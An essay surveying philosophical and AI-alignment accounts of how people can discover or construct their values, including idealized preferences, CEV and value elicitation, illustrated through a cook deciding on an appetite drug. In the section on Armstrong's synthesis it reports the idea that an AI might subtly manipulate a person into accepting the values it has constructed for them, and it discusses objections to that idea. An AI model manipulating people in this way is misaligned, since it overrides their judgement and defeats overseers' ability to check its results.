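In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell propose reward signals, such as the pleasure of a taste or a feeling of disgust, as a different source of evidence about a person's values. They suggest that the brain receives these signals and treats them as evidence, so people learn about their values roughly as they learn about anything else.

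Wentworth and Lorell think a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values can compactly summarise their reward signals. They don't think these values exist somewhere behind the signals. They compare values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist but about whom people can still be right or wrong, because the books describe him consistently. They acknowledge that people's reward signals might not fit such a summary.

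The proposal gives a sensible account of some changes of mind. Someone might think they value power, then feel unexpectedly squeamish when they have to step on others to get it. If they would have felt that way all along, they were wrong about their values. Their values have changed if their reward signals change permanently, as can happen when people have children.

Wentworth and Lorell also allow for corrupted signals. If half of a television screen suddenly turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is faulty, not that half of the object on screen has turned blue. In the same way, a person who feels a rush from a drug can attribute it to the drug rather than to their values. Suppose a smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that they value smoking for its own sake. They expect a 90% chance of feeling a rush if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. After feeling one, they should raise the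 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. But if they then learn that nicotine gives nearly everyone a rush, regardless of their values, the rush is no longer evidence and the probability returns to 30%.

This calculation works because the smoker has already decided that the rush and the value are separate. A reader objected that nothing could show whether they are separate. Suppose someone who loves singing finds it meaningless while they are ill. They could say that the illness is distorting their sense of its value, or that they value singing only while healthy. Both descriptions fit everything they have felt and will ever feel, so no evidence could decide between them.

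The objection has the same structure as Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem. Suppose a signal is the sum of a value and a distortion, and a cigarette produces a signal of 8. The smoker might value it at 8 with no distortion, at 0 with a distortion of 8, or at −8 with a distortion of 16. Any value fits any signal, given a suitable distortion. Choosing the shortest summary may not help, since "values health, and nicotine distorts the signal" is about as long as "values health and nicotine".

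Wentworth replied that good theories often include quantities that the data don't completely determine. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of its temperature, in the statistical sense, but temperature is still a useful idea. With enough particles, people who start with different reasonable assumptions end up with nearly the same estimate. Seeing someone smoke more cigarettes, however, wouldn't bring two observers closer to agreement if one thinks nicotine distorts the evidence of what the smoker values and the other thinks it reveals a pleasure worth having. Wentworth accepts that such people would differ because of the assumptions they started with.

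A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* suggested that those assumptions might come from whether people like or dislike the thought of themselves pursuing something. This may be why some people say a drug is hacking their reward system, while others say they love it. A smoker who calls the rush a distortion would then mainly be expressing disapproval of it. That disapproval might reflect something the smoker values or only a wish to please their doctor, and the smoker would need another assumption to tell which.

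## Philosophical arguments about fully informed preferences

A smoker who can't tell whether to trust a craving or their disapproval of it could ask which of the two they would keep if they knew more and thought more clearly. Several philosophers hold that something is good for a person because that person would want it under those conditions. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this view "idealizing subjectivism". Street answers her dilemma with one version of it, in which value depends on which judgements a person would keep after testing them against each other.

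The full-information view allows people to be wrong about their own good without giving anyone else final authority over it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in their own good if it had nothing to do with what motivates them. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a similar intuition that the standards for judging someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to that person's own ends.

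Cravings that people partly endorse are a hard case for theories of fully informed preferences. Suppose a cook thinks about food all day. She hates that she eats leftovers at midnight, but she believes the same appetite makes her good at her job, and she enjoys looking forward to dinner. Her doctor offers a weekly injection that would remove the craving all day, not only at midnight.

### From actual desires to improved ones

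Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith each proposed a theory of this kind. Harry Frankfurt's account of desires about desires and John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium use similar ideas, but neither defines what is good for a person.

| | What goes in | Flaws to correct | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Current desires | Ignorance and bad logic | The desires that survive |
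| Railton | The person's motivations and situation | Ignorance and errors of reasoning | What an informed self would want the actual person to want |
| Lewis | Desires about desires | Poor imagination | What the person would desire to desire |
| Smith | Beliefs and desires | False or missing beliefs, and desires that fit together badly | What a fully rational self would want the actual person to do |
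| Frankfurt | Desires, and desires about them | None | The desires the person wants to act on |
| Rawls | Principles and confident judgements | Conflicts between them | Principles and judgements that fit together |

In 1979 Brandt described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly reminds themselves of the relevant facts, without anyone praising or pressuring them, and sees which desires fade. If the cook eats at midnight because she thinks she can't sleep on an empty stomach, learning that she can might weaken the desire. But a craving that no fact can weaken passes Brandt's test, however much she hates it.

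Railton's 1986 theory allows for the different needs of informed and uninformed people. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 illustrated this with someone who wants to see a film. This person would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Railton therefore considers what the informed self would want the actual person to want. The cook's informed self wouldn't need the leaflet about side effects, but would want her to read it.

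*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009; first published in 1989) argues that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. His example was a thoughtful addict who desires a drugged daze but would love to be rid of the desire, and so doesn't value the daze. The ideal conditions mainly require imagining the options as fully as possible. The cook would picture a week without the craving, including the dinners, and then ask whether she still wanted to want food so much.

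In the same symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Smith argued that someone who judges an option desirable will be motivated to take it unless exhaustion, depression or something similar makes them irrational. In a 1994 book, he included coherence in full rationality. A fully rational person might adopt a general desire because it makes sense of many specific ones, and drop a desire that fits with none of their others. Smith also expected all fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances, which is a much stronger claim than the other theories need.

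Rawls's method can start from the cook's more confident opinions. Suppose she believes that people shouldn't use drugs to change what they want, but she was delighted when her brother took a drug to stop smoking. She can restore consistency by giving up the principle, deciding that her brother was wrong, or limiting the principle to wants that do no harm. People who use the method have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, and Carlsmith doubts that there is one correct balance.

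### Whether desires about desires have more authority

In 1971 Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates the craving and the other is happy to have it. Frankfurt thought that the first addict acts against his own will when he takes the drug, because he wants a different desire to move him. Wanting a desire to move you is more than wanting to have it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand patients, but doesn't want to take it.

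The cook resembles both addicts. At midnight she wants to resist her craving, but when she plans a menu she wants it to guide her. A drug that worked only at night would suit her, but the one on offer would also work while she plans menus.

Even if the cook had a single clear wish about her craving, it might not deserve priority. In 1975 Gary Watson objected that desires about desires are just more desires. Carlsmith raises the same problem using the example of someone who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes they didn't want this. Most of us side with the wish, but perhaps only because we think it is nicer. The cook's wish to be rid of her appetite might come from years of remarks about her weight, while her love of food began in her grandmother's kitchen. She could ask whether she wants to have the wish, and then whether she wants to want that, but nothing guarantees that these questions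 will end.

Frankfurt replied that a person can end it by committing decisively to one of their desires. This describes people who have made up their minds, which the cook hasn't done. Frankfurt's account might help her understand why she feels divided, but it doesn't tell her which desire to commit to.

### A reason to idealize

David Enoch, the realist who proposed the third-factor account, asked in 2005 why anyone who bases value on attitudes should want to improve the attitudes first. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) recounts Enoch's comparison with a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Likewise, if the cook's desires make things good for her, it is unclear how better-informed desires would be more accurate. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealize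 attitudes to get the answers they already consider right, which would mean they are relying on some standard other than the person's attitudes.

Sobel answered that a desire formed in ignorance isn't really for the option as it is. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants a marriage that isn't available. Information helps by connecting her desire to the actual option, and we don't need to know in advance what she should want.

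Sobel compared this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have people cleanse their palates, check that they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order of the flavours. These steps make the result more accurate, though nobody knows beforehand which flavour will win. He added that philosophers who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose wishes are so hard to predict.

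This is a good reason to tell the cook about semaglutide's side effects. Some patients taking it developed an aversion to certain foods, which would matter a lot to someone who tastes sauces for a living. But a person tasting ice cream usually wants the flavour they will enjoy most, and only has to find out which one that is, whereas the cook doesn't know whether enjoyment is what she should be looking for.

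Most of the corrections philosophers want to make to people's preferences go beyond fixing mistakes about means. Carlsmith lists eight typical cases and thinks only one straightforwardly involves such a mistake. In that case, a man wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unfeeling robot. In another, a man is about to buy a grand piano, though he knows the $10,000 could save several lives. He would give the money away if he pictured those lives vividly. He already has the facts, so anyone who says the vivid picture reveals his true values is choosing one of his attitudes over another. Sobel could answer that a vivid picture is part of knowing what an option is like, but then the man should picture the piano just as vividly.

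Enoch made an exception for philosophers who offer idealization as a reform of ordinary thinking about value rather than a description of it. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered it as a reform. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### Too many lives for one adviser

An adviser with a perfect forecast would have to know what every possible life is like. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes fully informed preferences unworkable as a standard of well-being. For example, an adviser who has experienced one first kiss can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody.

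The adviser might live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe Sobel's doubts about this:

- Remembering a life after living thousands of others may be so different from living it that the adviser can no longer judge it properly.
- The process might drive the adviser mad.
- A sane adviser who had known much better lives might think the actual person would be better off dead, as people sometimes think about life after a severe brain injury.

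Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that the difficulty is more basic than memory. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, explains that someone can taste liquorice ice cream and then peach without becoming a different person. But a person has to be sensitive to appreciate a life of close attention to other people's feelings, and obtuse to appreciate a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled character on which to base a preference between them.

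The cook's options are less extreme, but she faces a mild version of this problem. A day without craving may look empty to someone who craves food, while the craving may look like a nuisance to someone who doesn't. Her limitations also help determine what she values, since she might enjoy a dinner less if she already knew exactly how it would taste. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that full-information theories remove limitations that shape our capacity to value things as we do.

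Rosati also argued that people may not care what their adviser wants. A person who tactlessly points out their friends' faults would need more empathy to understand how much this hurts. An adviser with that empathy would tell them to stop, but the person might be as unmoved as a chocolate-hater who hears that an imaginary version of them loves chocolate. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replied that a person's ideals are among their motivations. If the tactless person would like to be kinder, the advice appeals to something they already care about. This reply doesn't cover someone without that ideal, but it is also less clear that kindness would be one of that person's values.

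Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament of possible selves, who each live one life and then vote and trade. They were discussing how an AI might work out what people would want under coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI goals. Nobody in the parliament needs to forget anything, and the voting combines their views. But no member can compare all the lives from experience, and if most possible lives would drive the person insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. They think these defects matter less if the parliament is only used to estimate what someone values. Unlike a definition, an estimate can be useful without being right in every case.

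### The same facts in another form or order

Brandt applied his procedure to a professor who would prefer a post elsewhere if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him. As Velleman (1988) recounts in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Brandt thought that if the professor discovered his reason for staying was irrational, the discovery would solve his practical problem.

Velleman objected that the facts alone don't determine which desires survive. The same fact can affect people differently when presented as a sentence, picture, number or story, and the disease problem shows that this can happen even in matters of life and death. The cook's doctor could truthfully tell her that the drug will free her from thinking about food, or that it will take away her appetite. If she wants the drug after the first description and refuses it after the second, we can't say what she would want "given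 the facts" without choosing a description.

Some descriptions are clearly better than others. For example, Tversky and Kahneman gave people who wanted more money a better description of their options by doing the addition for them. But the cook has no agreed aim that would show which description is clearer.

Loeb argued that the order in which people receive information may affect what they end up valuing, even if they eventually hear all of it. In an everyday example from Carlsmith, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. They move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. If they had met someone else first, they might have heard all the same arguments later and found them unconvincing.

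Some information may also change a person so much that it is hard to call the result a correction. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or logical errors, regularly turns readers into egoists and would do the same to him. He considers the novel a kind of brainwashing, but if his informed self has read everything, including this novel, that self would consider egoism an insight.

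Whether an influence could have convinced someone of anything seems to be a poor test of whether to distrust it. The test gives us reason to distrust a brilliant speaker who can argue either side, but it also counts against people's love of their hometown, since they become attached to whatever town they grow up in. Hardly anyone takes this as a reason to give up that love. The test also gives no reason to distrust the novel, which persuades people of only one thing.

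In the cook's case, the drug could have the same role as the novel. She can't be fully informed about life without the craving until she has lived it. Taking the drug would give her that experience, but it would also remove one of the desires she is trying to assess.

### Choosing a procedure

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an adviser whose brain is the size of a galaxy. The adviser wants to build vast numbers of tiny mirrored machines that reflect light in intricate patterns. The best explanation it can give the actual person is that this is something like happiness, with an element of abstract jazz. The person could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the adviser says this would be a terrible mistake. The person would agree after going through the same changes as the adviser, but that doesn't tell them whether the changes are an improvement.

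To answer that, they need some way to choose between procedures, and Carlsmith considers three:

1. They could look for a procedure that is best whatever anyone's attitudes are. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but a fully informed person can still have conflicting desires. Someone must decide, for example, whether to trust calm reflection or strong sympathy. If there are no truths about value apart from people's attitudes, the facts can't decide this.
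2. They could use the procedure they favour now. But they may favour different ones on different days, and may favour a bad one. Some people would happily fix their present beliefs for ever and never learn what they had missed.
3. They could use the procedure they would favour after idealization. This is circular unless they already know how to idealize. It also isn't enough that a procedure leads people to approve of it, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment.

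Adding more checks doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose we define a person's values as what ten copies of them would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. Choosing those numbers over a hundred copies and a billion years seems arbitrary. A scientist can stop checking when a result is accurate enough, but here the procedure defines the person's values, so there is no correct answer to compare a result with until someone has specified the procedure.

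These arguments are a problem for theories that define a person's values by what her ideal self would want, but much less of a problem for ordinary advice. The cook can know that she should sleep on the decision without knowing what she would think after a billion years.

### Smaller ideals and partial answers

Defenders of idealization can require less of the adviser. Norlin suggests that it might know only everything the actual person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself wrote about ordinary good conditions, in which a person has the available information and isn't in emotional distress. Sobel notes that Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that even Railton's adviser can reasonably want for us only what it could support with information it could reliably give us. On Shemmer's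 reading, the galaxy-sized brain couldn't make its mirrored machines good for a person who can't understand the case for them.

For the cook, a modest version would mean learning about the side effects, talking to other cooks who take the drug, and thinking about the drug when she is neither hungry nor full. This is feasible, and it keeps the adviser recognisably like her. But there may be facts she can't grasp that would have changed her mind. She also has to decide how much idealization is enough, which will depend partly on what she cares about. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposed taking small steps, each approved by the self who took the last one. The commenter expected this to work well for obvious and urgent problems, such as the risk of extinction or destructive conflict, and then to leave hard questions about which improvements are best.

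A person could also count only what her various ideal selves agree on. Carlsmith thinks that none of his plausible ideal selves would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to either. The cook's ideal selves would probably all want her to stay healthy and enjoy meals with her family, but they may disagree about whether her appetite is worth its drawbacks, which is the question she wants to answer. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule for inconsistent choices, this approach gives few answers that a person could reasonably reject, but it often gives no answer at all.

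Where the selves disagree, there may be no fact about what the cook values. Carlsmith points out that some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person can have. Similarly, the cook can have real values without a precise rate at which she would trade health for appetite. This view is sensible, and it fits the experiments in which people were steady about clear moral cases and wavered over close ones. But people rarely have to act on whether a borderline case counts as bald, whereas the cook has to accept or refuse the injection.

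Carlsmith himself thinks her choice would then help create her values, an idea he takes partly from Chang. He describes a friend who worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just one more fact for him to respond to. On this view, ideal selves are advisers, and a person decides how far to follow each one.

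Carlsmith admits to having no complete answer to what makes such a choice better than tossing a coin, but notes that people who choose in this way aren't indifferent between their options. Their past experiences and current commitments also inform the choice. If the cook decides that her appetite is part of who she is, it will be because of her work and her memories of meals, and a decision that ignored these would probably not last.

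### Choices that change the person choosing

The theories so far mostly compare a person with a better-informed version of themselves. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where experiencing an option gives a person both new information and new preferences. One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but that you can't understand what it is like until you try it. Being a vampire may be as good as they say, or they may love it only because becoming vampires changed their preferences.

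Paul argues that having a child can be similar. People who try to choose by imagining how it will feel lack the experience they would need to do so, and having a child may change what they care about. She suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover what it is like and who they will become. This makes sense for someone curious about a new life, but it is little help to the cook, who could be curious about life on the drug and still think curiosity a poor reason to risk her career.

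Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes to take both the present and the later self into account. A person gives each self a weight and averages their ratings of each option. Suppose the cook now gives life on the drug 4 out of 10 and life without it 6. If she took the drug, she would come to rate her life at 8, and if she didn't, she would go on rating it at 6. If *w* is the weight of her present self, then:

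- drug = 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*)
- no drug = 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

With equal weights, both options score 6. She should take the drug if she gives her later self more than half the weight, and refuse it if she gives less than half. She can also include her uncertainty about her later self's rating. If there is a 25% chance that aversions to food will spoil her work and lower that rating from 8 to 4, the expected rating is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. With equal weights, the drug then scores 5.5, so she should refuse it.

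The calculation shows her what the decision depends on, but the result depends heavily on the weights, which are themselves a judgement about what matters. The method also assumes that an 8 means the same to both selves. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard's view that comparing one person's preferences at different times is as hard as comparing those of different people. Another problem is that a drug that made people delighted with any life at all would get very high ratings from their later selves. Pettigrew considers giving less weight to selves who have less in common with the present one, which would reduce this problem but would also give less weight to a later self who had grown wiser.

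In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard questions whether people usually change their values in a single decision. A student who takes a class in classical music may not enjoy the music yet, but suspects there is something in it to enjoy. Their reason for attending is provisional, because they expect to understand that reason better once they have learned to listen. They acquire the value gradually, through practice, so they never have to decide on behalf of a future self they don't know.

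The cook might aspire to eat calmly and stop when she has had enough. She could practise this with or without the drug, and the drug might make it easier. But if the drug only removed her craving, she would lose a want without learning to value anything new. Callard's account fits gradual changes like the cook's practice better than sudden ones. The effort doesn't prove that the goal was worthwhile, since people can also patiently train themselves to admire something worthless.

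Unlike a new parent or a vampire, the cook can probably reverse her choice. She could take the drug for a few months, write down what she thinks of her life, then stop and do the same once her appetite has returned. Both times she would have recent experience of living with and without the craving, though she wouldn't be impartial. If she prefers life without the craving both times, or life with it both times, she has fairly good evidence of what she values. If she prefers whichever condition she is in at the time, she will have to decide without that evidence.

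## Procedures for building one coherent set of values

A person could follow a fixed procedure to turn all their conflicting preferences into one coherent set. This could help someone who always prefers whichever life she is currently living, because she can't settle which life she values more by asking herself again. Researchers have designed several such procedures, mostly for AI systems that would act on people's behalf. The simplest is designed to change as few preferences as possible.

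### Repairing a cycle with the fewest changes

niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, draws a person's preferences as arrows between options. An arrow from A to B means that the person prefers A to B. In a consistent ranking, every pair of options has exactly one arrow, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. Adding or deleting an arrow counts as one edit, so reversing an arrow takes two. The procedure picks the ranking that needs the fewest edits. It resembles the fewest-swaps rule for choices, but it counts each preference once, however often the person acted on it.

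The candidate with three academic contracts prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Six rankings are possible:

| Ranking, best first | Preferences to reverse | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 2 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 4 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 4 |

Three rankings tie for the fewest edits, and each puts a different contract first. The candidate needs another preference to break the tie, such as a view about whether rank or pay should take priority.

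Knowing how strong each preference is would also help. In the longer *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav considers a method called HodgeRank, which scores every option so that the differences between scores match the strengths as closely as possible. Suppose the candidate prefers A to B by 10 units, B to C by 7, and C to A by only 1. The best-fitting scores are 3 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C. These scores account for 4 units of the first preference, 1 unit of the second and −5 of the third. The remaining 6 units of each preference form a cycle that no scores can reproduce, so the method discards them. The full professorship (A) wins because the candidate gives up their weakest preference, C over A. If all three preferences are equally strong, every contract gets the same score and the tie remains.

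Ties become more common as the number of options grows. niplav counted the tied rankings for every possible diagram with up to five options, and for random samples of larger diagrams:

| Options | Possible rankings | Average number tied for fewest edits | Diagrams with a single best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 120 | 9.4 | 10% |
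| 6 | 720 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 36.4 | 4% |

These averages give every diagram equal weight, including those with hardly any arrows. Real people's preferences are probably more orderly, so they would produce fewer ties. With seven options, the method leaves only about 36 of the 5,040 possible rankings.

Repairing preferences with the fewest edits can damage parts that were already consistent. Someone might rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently but contradict themselves about food in general, and the repair sometimes changes the fruit or dairy ranking. niplav proved that any method that preserves each consistent part in at least one of its answers must sometimes return an enormous number of answers. The repair does preserve clear divisions between groups, so if the candidate prefers every academic contract to every job in sales, the repaired ranking will too.

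The method doesn't yet cover gambles, because niplav (2023) found no satisfactory way to repair conflicts like the one between Allais's choices. niplav adopted the standard axioms for convenience, without endorsing them as an ideal or assuming that consistent people are better people.

A reader of niplav's draft suggested that people's meta-preferences should influence the repair, perhaps by penalizing deletions more than additions. That wouldn't help the candidate choose among the three tied repairs, because each deletes one arrow and adds one. The penalty would have to depend on which preference the candidate gives up, which requires knowing something about why they hold it.

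### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, proposed a procedure in 2019 that gives meta-preferences a large role. It would produce a utility function for one person at one time, which an AI could then use as its goal. Armstrong thought there was at least a 10% chance of reaching safe AI this way. The steps are roughly these:

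1. Find the person's partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, within the person's own mental picture of the world. "I wish I was rich", as opposed to poor, is an example.
2. Fill the gaps with short hypothetical questions. Long or strange questions could create preferences that weren't there before.
3. Label each preference. Some are about the world, some are about what kind of person to be, and some are meta-preferences.
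4. Extend each preference to new situations and give it a weight. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
5. Use the meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the others.
6. Add everything up, and check that the result isn't disastrous.

The first step contains the normative assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong defines these mental comparisons as preferences, and acknowledges that nothing forces anyone to define them this way.

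In a simplified example, a smoker's wish for a cigarette tonight has a weight of 6 and the health they would lose by smoking it has a weight of 5, so smoking wins by 1. If the smoker also wishes they didn't want cigarettes, and this meta-preference halves the weight of the craving, abstaining wins by 5 − 3 = 2. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, smoking still wins by 5.4 − 5 = 0.4. In Armstrong's scheme a meta-preference doesn't automatically win, so a vague desire to live up to some standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person.

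The procedure also removes preferences based on factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a colleague only because they mistakenly think it would make them happy and respected, the procedure keeps the wishes for happiness and respect and drops the wish to date the colleague. It doesn't remove bad values, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function.

Armstrong says that his procedure constructs a person's values rather than finding them. He thinks it would be dangerous to assume that a finished set already exists, because the theories that posit one offer no effective method for finding it. His own method involves some arbitrary choices, and he hopes that any reasonable version of it would avoid disaster. He may well be right, but reasonable versions could still produce quite different sets of values. For example, two versions might both keep the smoker fed, safe and in good company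 but lead to different conclusions about cigarettes.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises two doubts about the steps. The first step, recovering the mental picture behind a preference, may contain much of the difficulty because it requires a good understanding of how people think. Meta-preferences are also an unreliable guide, since people often propose rules for combining their preferences that would be disastrous if followed. Another reader asked how a machine could extend a preference for "positive conscious experiences" to every possible physical system when nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that ordinary machine learning couldn't yet do this, but he considered it part of a separate problem, working out what a person's concepts refer to.

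Short questions may be less reliable than Armstrong hopes. The disease problem is only a few sentences long, but many people answer it differently when it mentions deaths instead of lives saved. Whoever runs the procedure would have to choose a wording, or average the answers to different wordings and hope that the errors cancel.

Armstrong also expects that people would almost inevitably reject the result if an AI told them "this is what you really prefer", partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving people in constructing their values so that they accept the result more readily. Another possibility he raises is that an AI with a safe enough result might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. One reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more. Manipulation also creates a problem for checking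 the result, because if the AI is allowed to change what a person thinks until they agree, their agreement is no longer evidence that the result was right.

### What people would want if they knew more

Armstrong starts from what a person prefers now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI look much further ahead, and do so for all of humanity. He wrote the proposal quickly and reported a new insight two days later, but thought the text still wasn't far off.

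LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. The AI would then look for the wishes on which these predictions converge. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without getting him the diamond he wants.

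These conditions can conflict. A smoker who knew more might realise how little harm one cigarette does and worry less about it, but the same smoker, if they were more like the person they wish to be, might never smoke again. Maturing alongside other people could lead to either outcome, depending on who those people were. The proposal doesn't give a formula for balancing these changes.

For Yudkowsky, wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people's strongly oppose them. He distinguishes three things that should make the AI more cautious:

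- Spread is uncertainty about what a person would come to want.
- Muddle is conflict within one person's extrapolated wishes.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI not to choose among people's wishes where they don't cohere, and to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the goal as combining the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach and acting on what has the most coherent support among them. He adds that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf, which may explain some of his caution.

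The caution makes the proposal safer but less informative. Nearly all the smoker's possible futures probably include a wish to avoid lung cancer, which the smoker already knew about. If half of them include an occasional cigarette with friends and half don't, the procedure doesn't answer the question that was bothering the smoker.

In 2010, Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested dropping the extrapolation from Yudkowsky's proposal and looking for a compact, consistent set of goals close to what people value now. This resembles niplav's repair, but it combines the values of many people. Armstrong worries that people who reflect for a very long time could drift to a view by something like a random walk. If so, agreement among a person's future selves might only show that they had all drifted to the same place. The general objections to idealization also apply to extrapolation, because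 someone has to choose which changes count as improvements before the AI can predict their effects.

The condition about maturing together makes it even harder for a person to learn their own values, although it makes sense as a way to reduce conflict within humanity. If the procedure predicts that a solitary person would come to love company after centuries of imagined togetherness, that prediction may reflect the effects of togetherness more than the person's values.

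### Reasons that don't fit into one number

niplav's repair ends in a single ranking, and Armstrong's synthesis ends in a single utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a utility function could represent what people care about, even if someone had perfect access to their preferences.

One reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give is that people may have no common scale for their values. In their example, someone can either stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. A utility function can't represent that, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. They also cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

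Intervals are one way to represent a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose someone torn between law and music gives law a value of 6 to 8 and music a value of 5 to 9, and prefers one option only when its whole interval lies above the other's. The intervals overlap, so the person prefers neither career. A small raise moves law to between 6.1 and 8.1, but the intervals still overlap. They describe the person better than single numbers would, though their endpoints seem just as hard to discover.

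Their other main objection is that a preference only ranks one thing above another, without the reason for the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each of their values, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs the results against each other as far as they can, which may leave gaps, and then decides. In this model people can have stable values but unstable preferences, because they weigh the results anew in each situation. This fits the kidney experiments, where people wavered mainly when the considerations conflicted.

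*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts their career before their relationships has the same preference ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists who want to exclude choices made under pressure or addiction therefore need a standard from outside the ranking. Writing values down as plain text has a different weakness, because a slogan such as "family values" may express a considered view or mainly show which side someone is on.

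Edelman and colleagues therefore propose recording values along with the reasons for them and the connections between them. A person might value health so that they can be there for their children. They also describe when a new value improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission or by showing how to balance two values that conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact could come to value respect for the person they are talking to, and use that to judge when each matters more.

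This could help the smoker more than another attempt at weighing. If they value the evening cigarette because it gives them ten minutes outside with colleagues, they could keep that time by going out with a cup of tea instead. Ranking smoking against abstaining would never have revealed this option. But the method works only if the smoker's stated reason is the real one, and people can invent reasons. If the smoker stands outside with the tea and feels only the craving, they will at least have learned that the company wasn't the main attraction.

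Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Their approach also relies on a normative assumption, since somebody has to define what counts as a value. They think a definition can restrict the form of a value without dictating its content, as grammar does for sentences. In practice, form and content are hard to separate. For example, a definition that excludes "acquiring wealth" because wealth is only a means will seem wrong to anyone who sincerely admires a great fortune for its own sake.

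### Interviewing 500 Americans about their values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried out one such procedure, called moral graph elicitation. All three later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, so its praise for the procedure isn't independent support.

The study had 500 participants, who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. Participants then discussed with GPT-4, a language model, what a chatbot should consider when it answers.

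The model's questions were meant to get past slogans. Someone who said that abortion is murder could be asked what good thing this rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. The model then wrote a "values card" listing what the person pays attention to in such choices, leaving out things that are only means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, but only the second would count as a value. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one.

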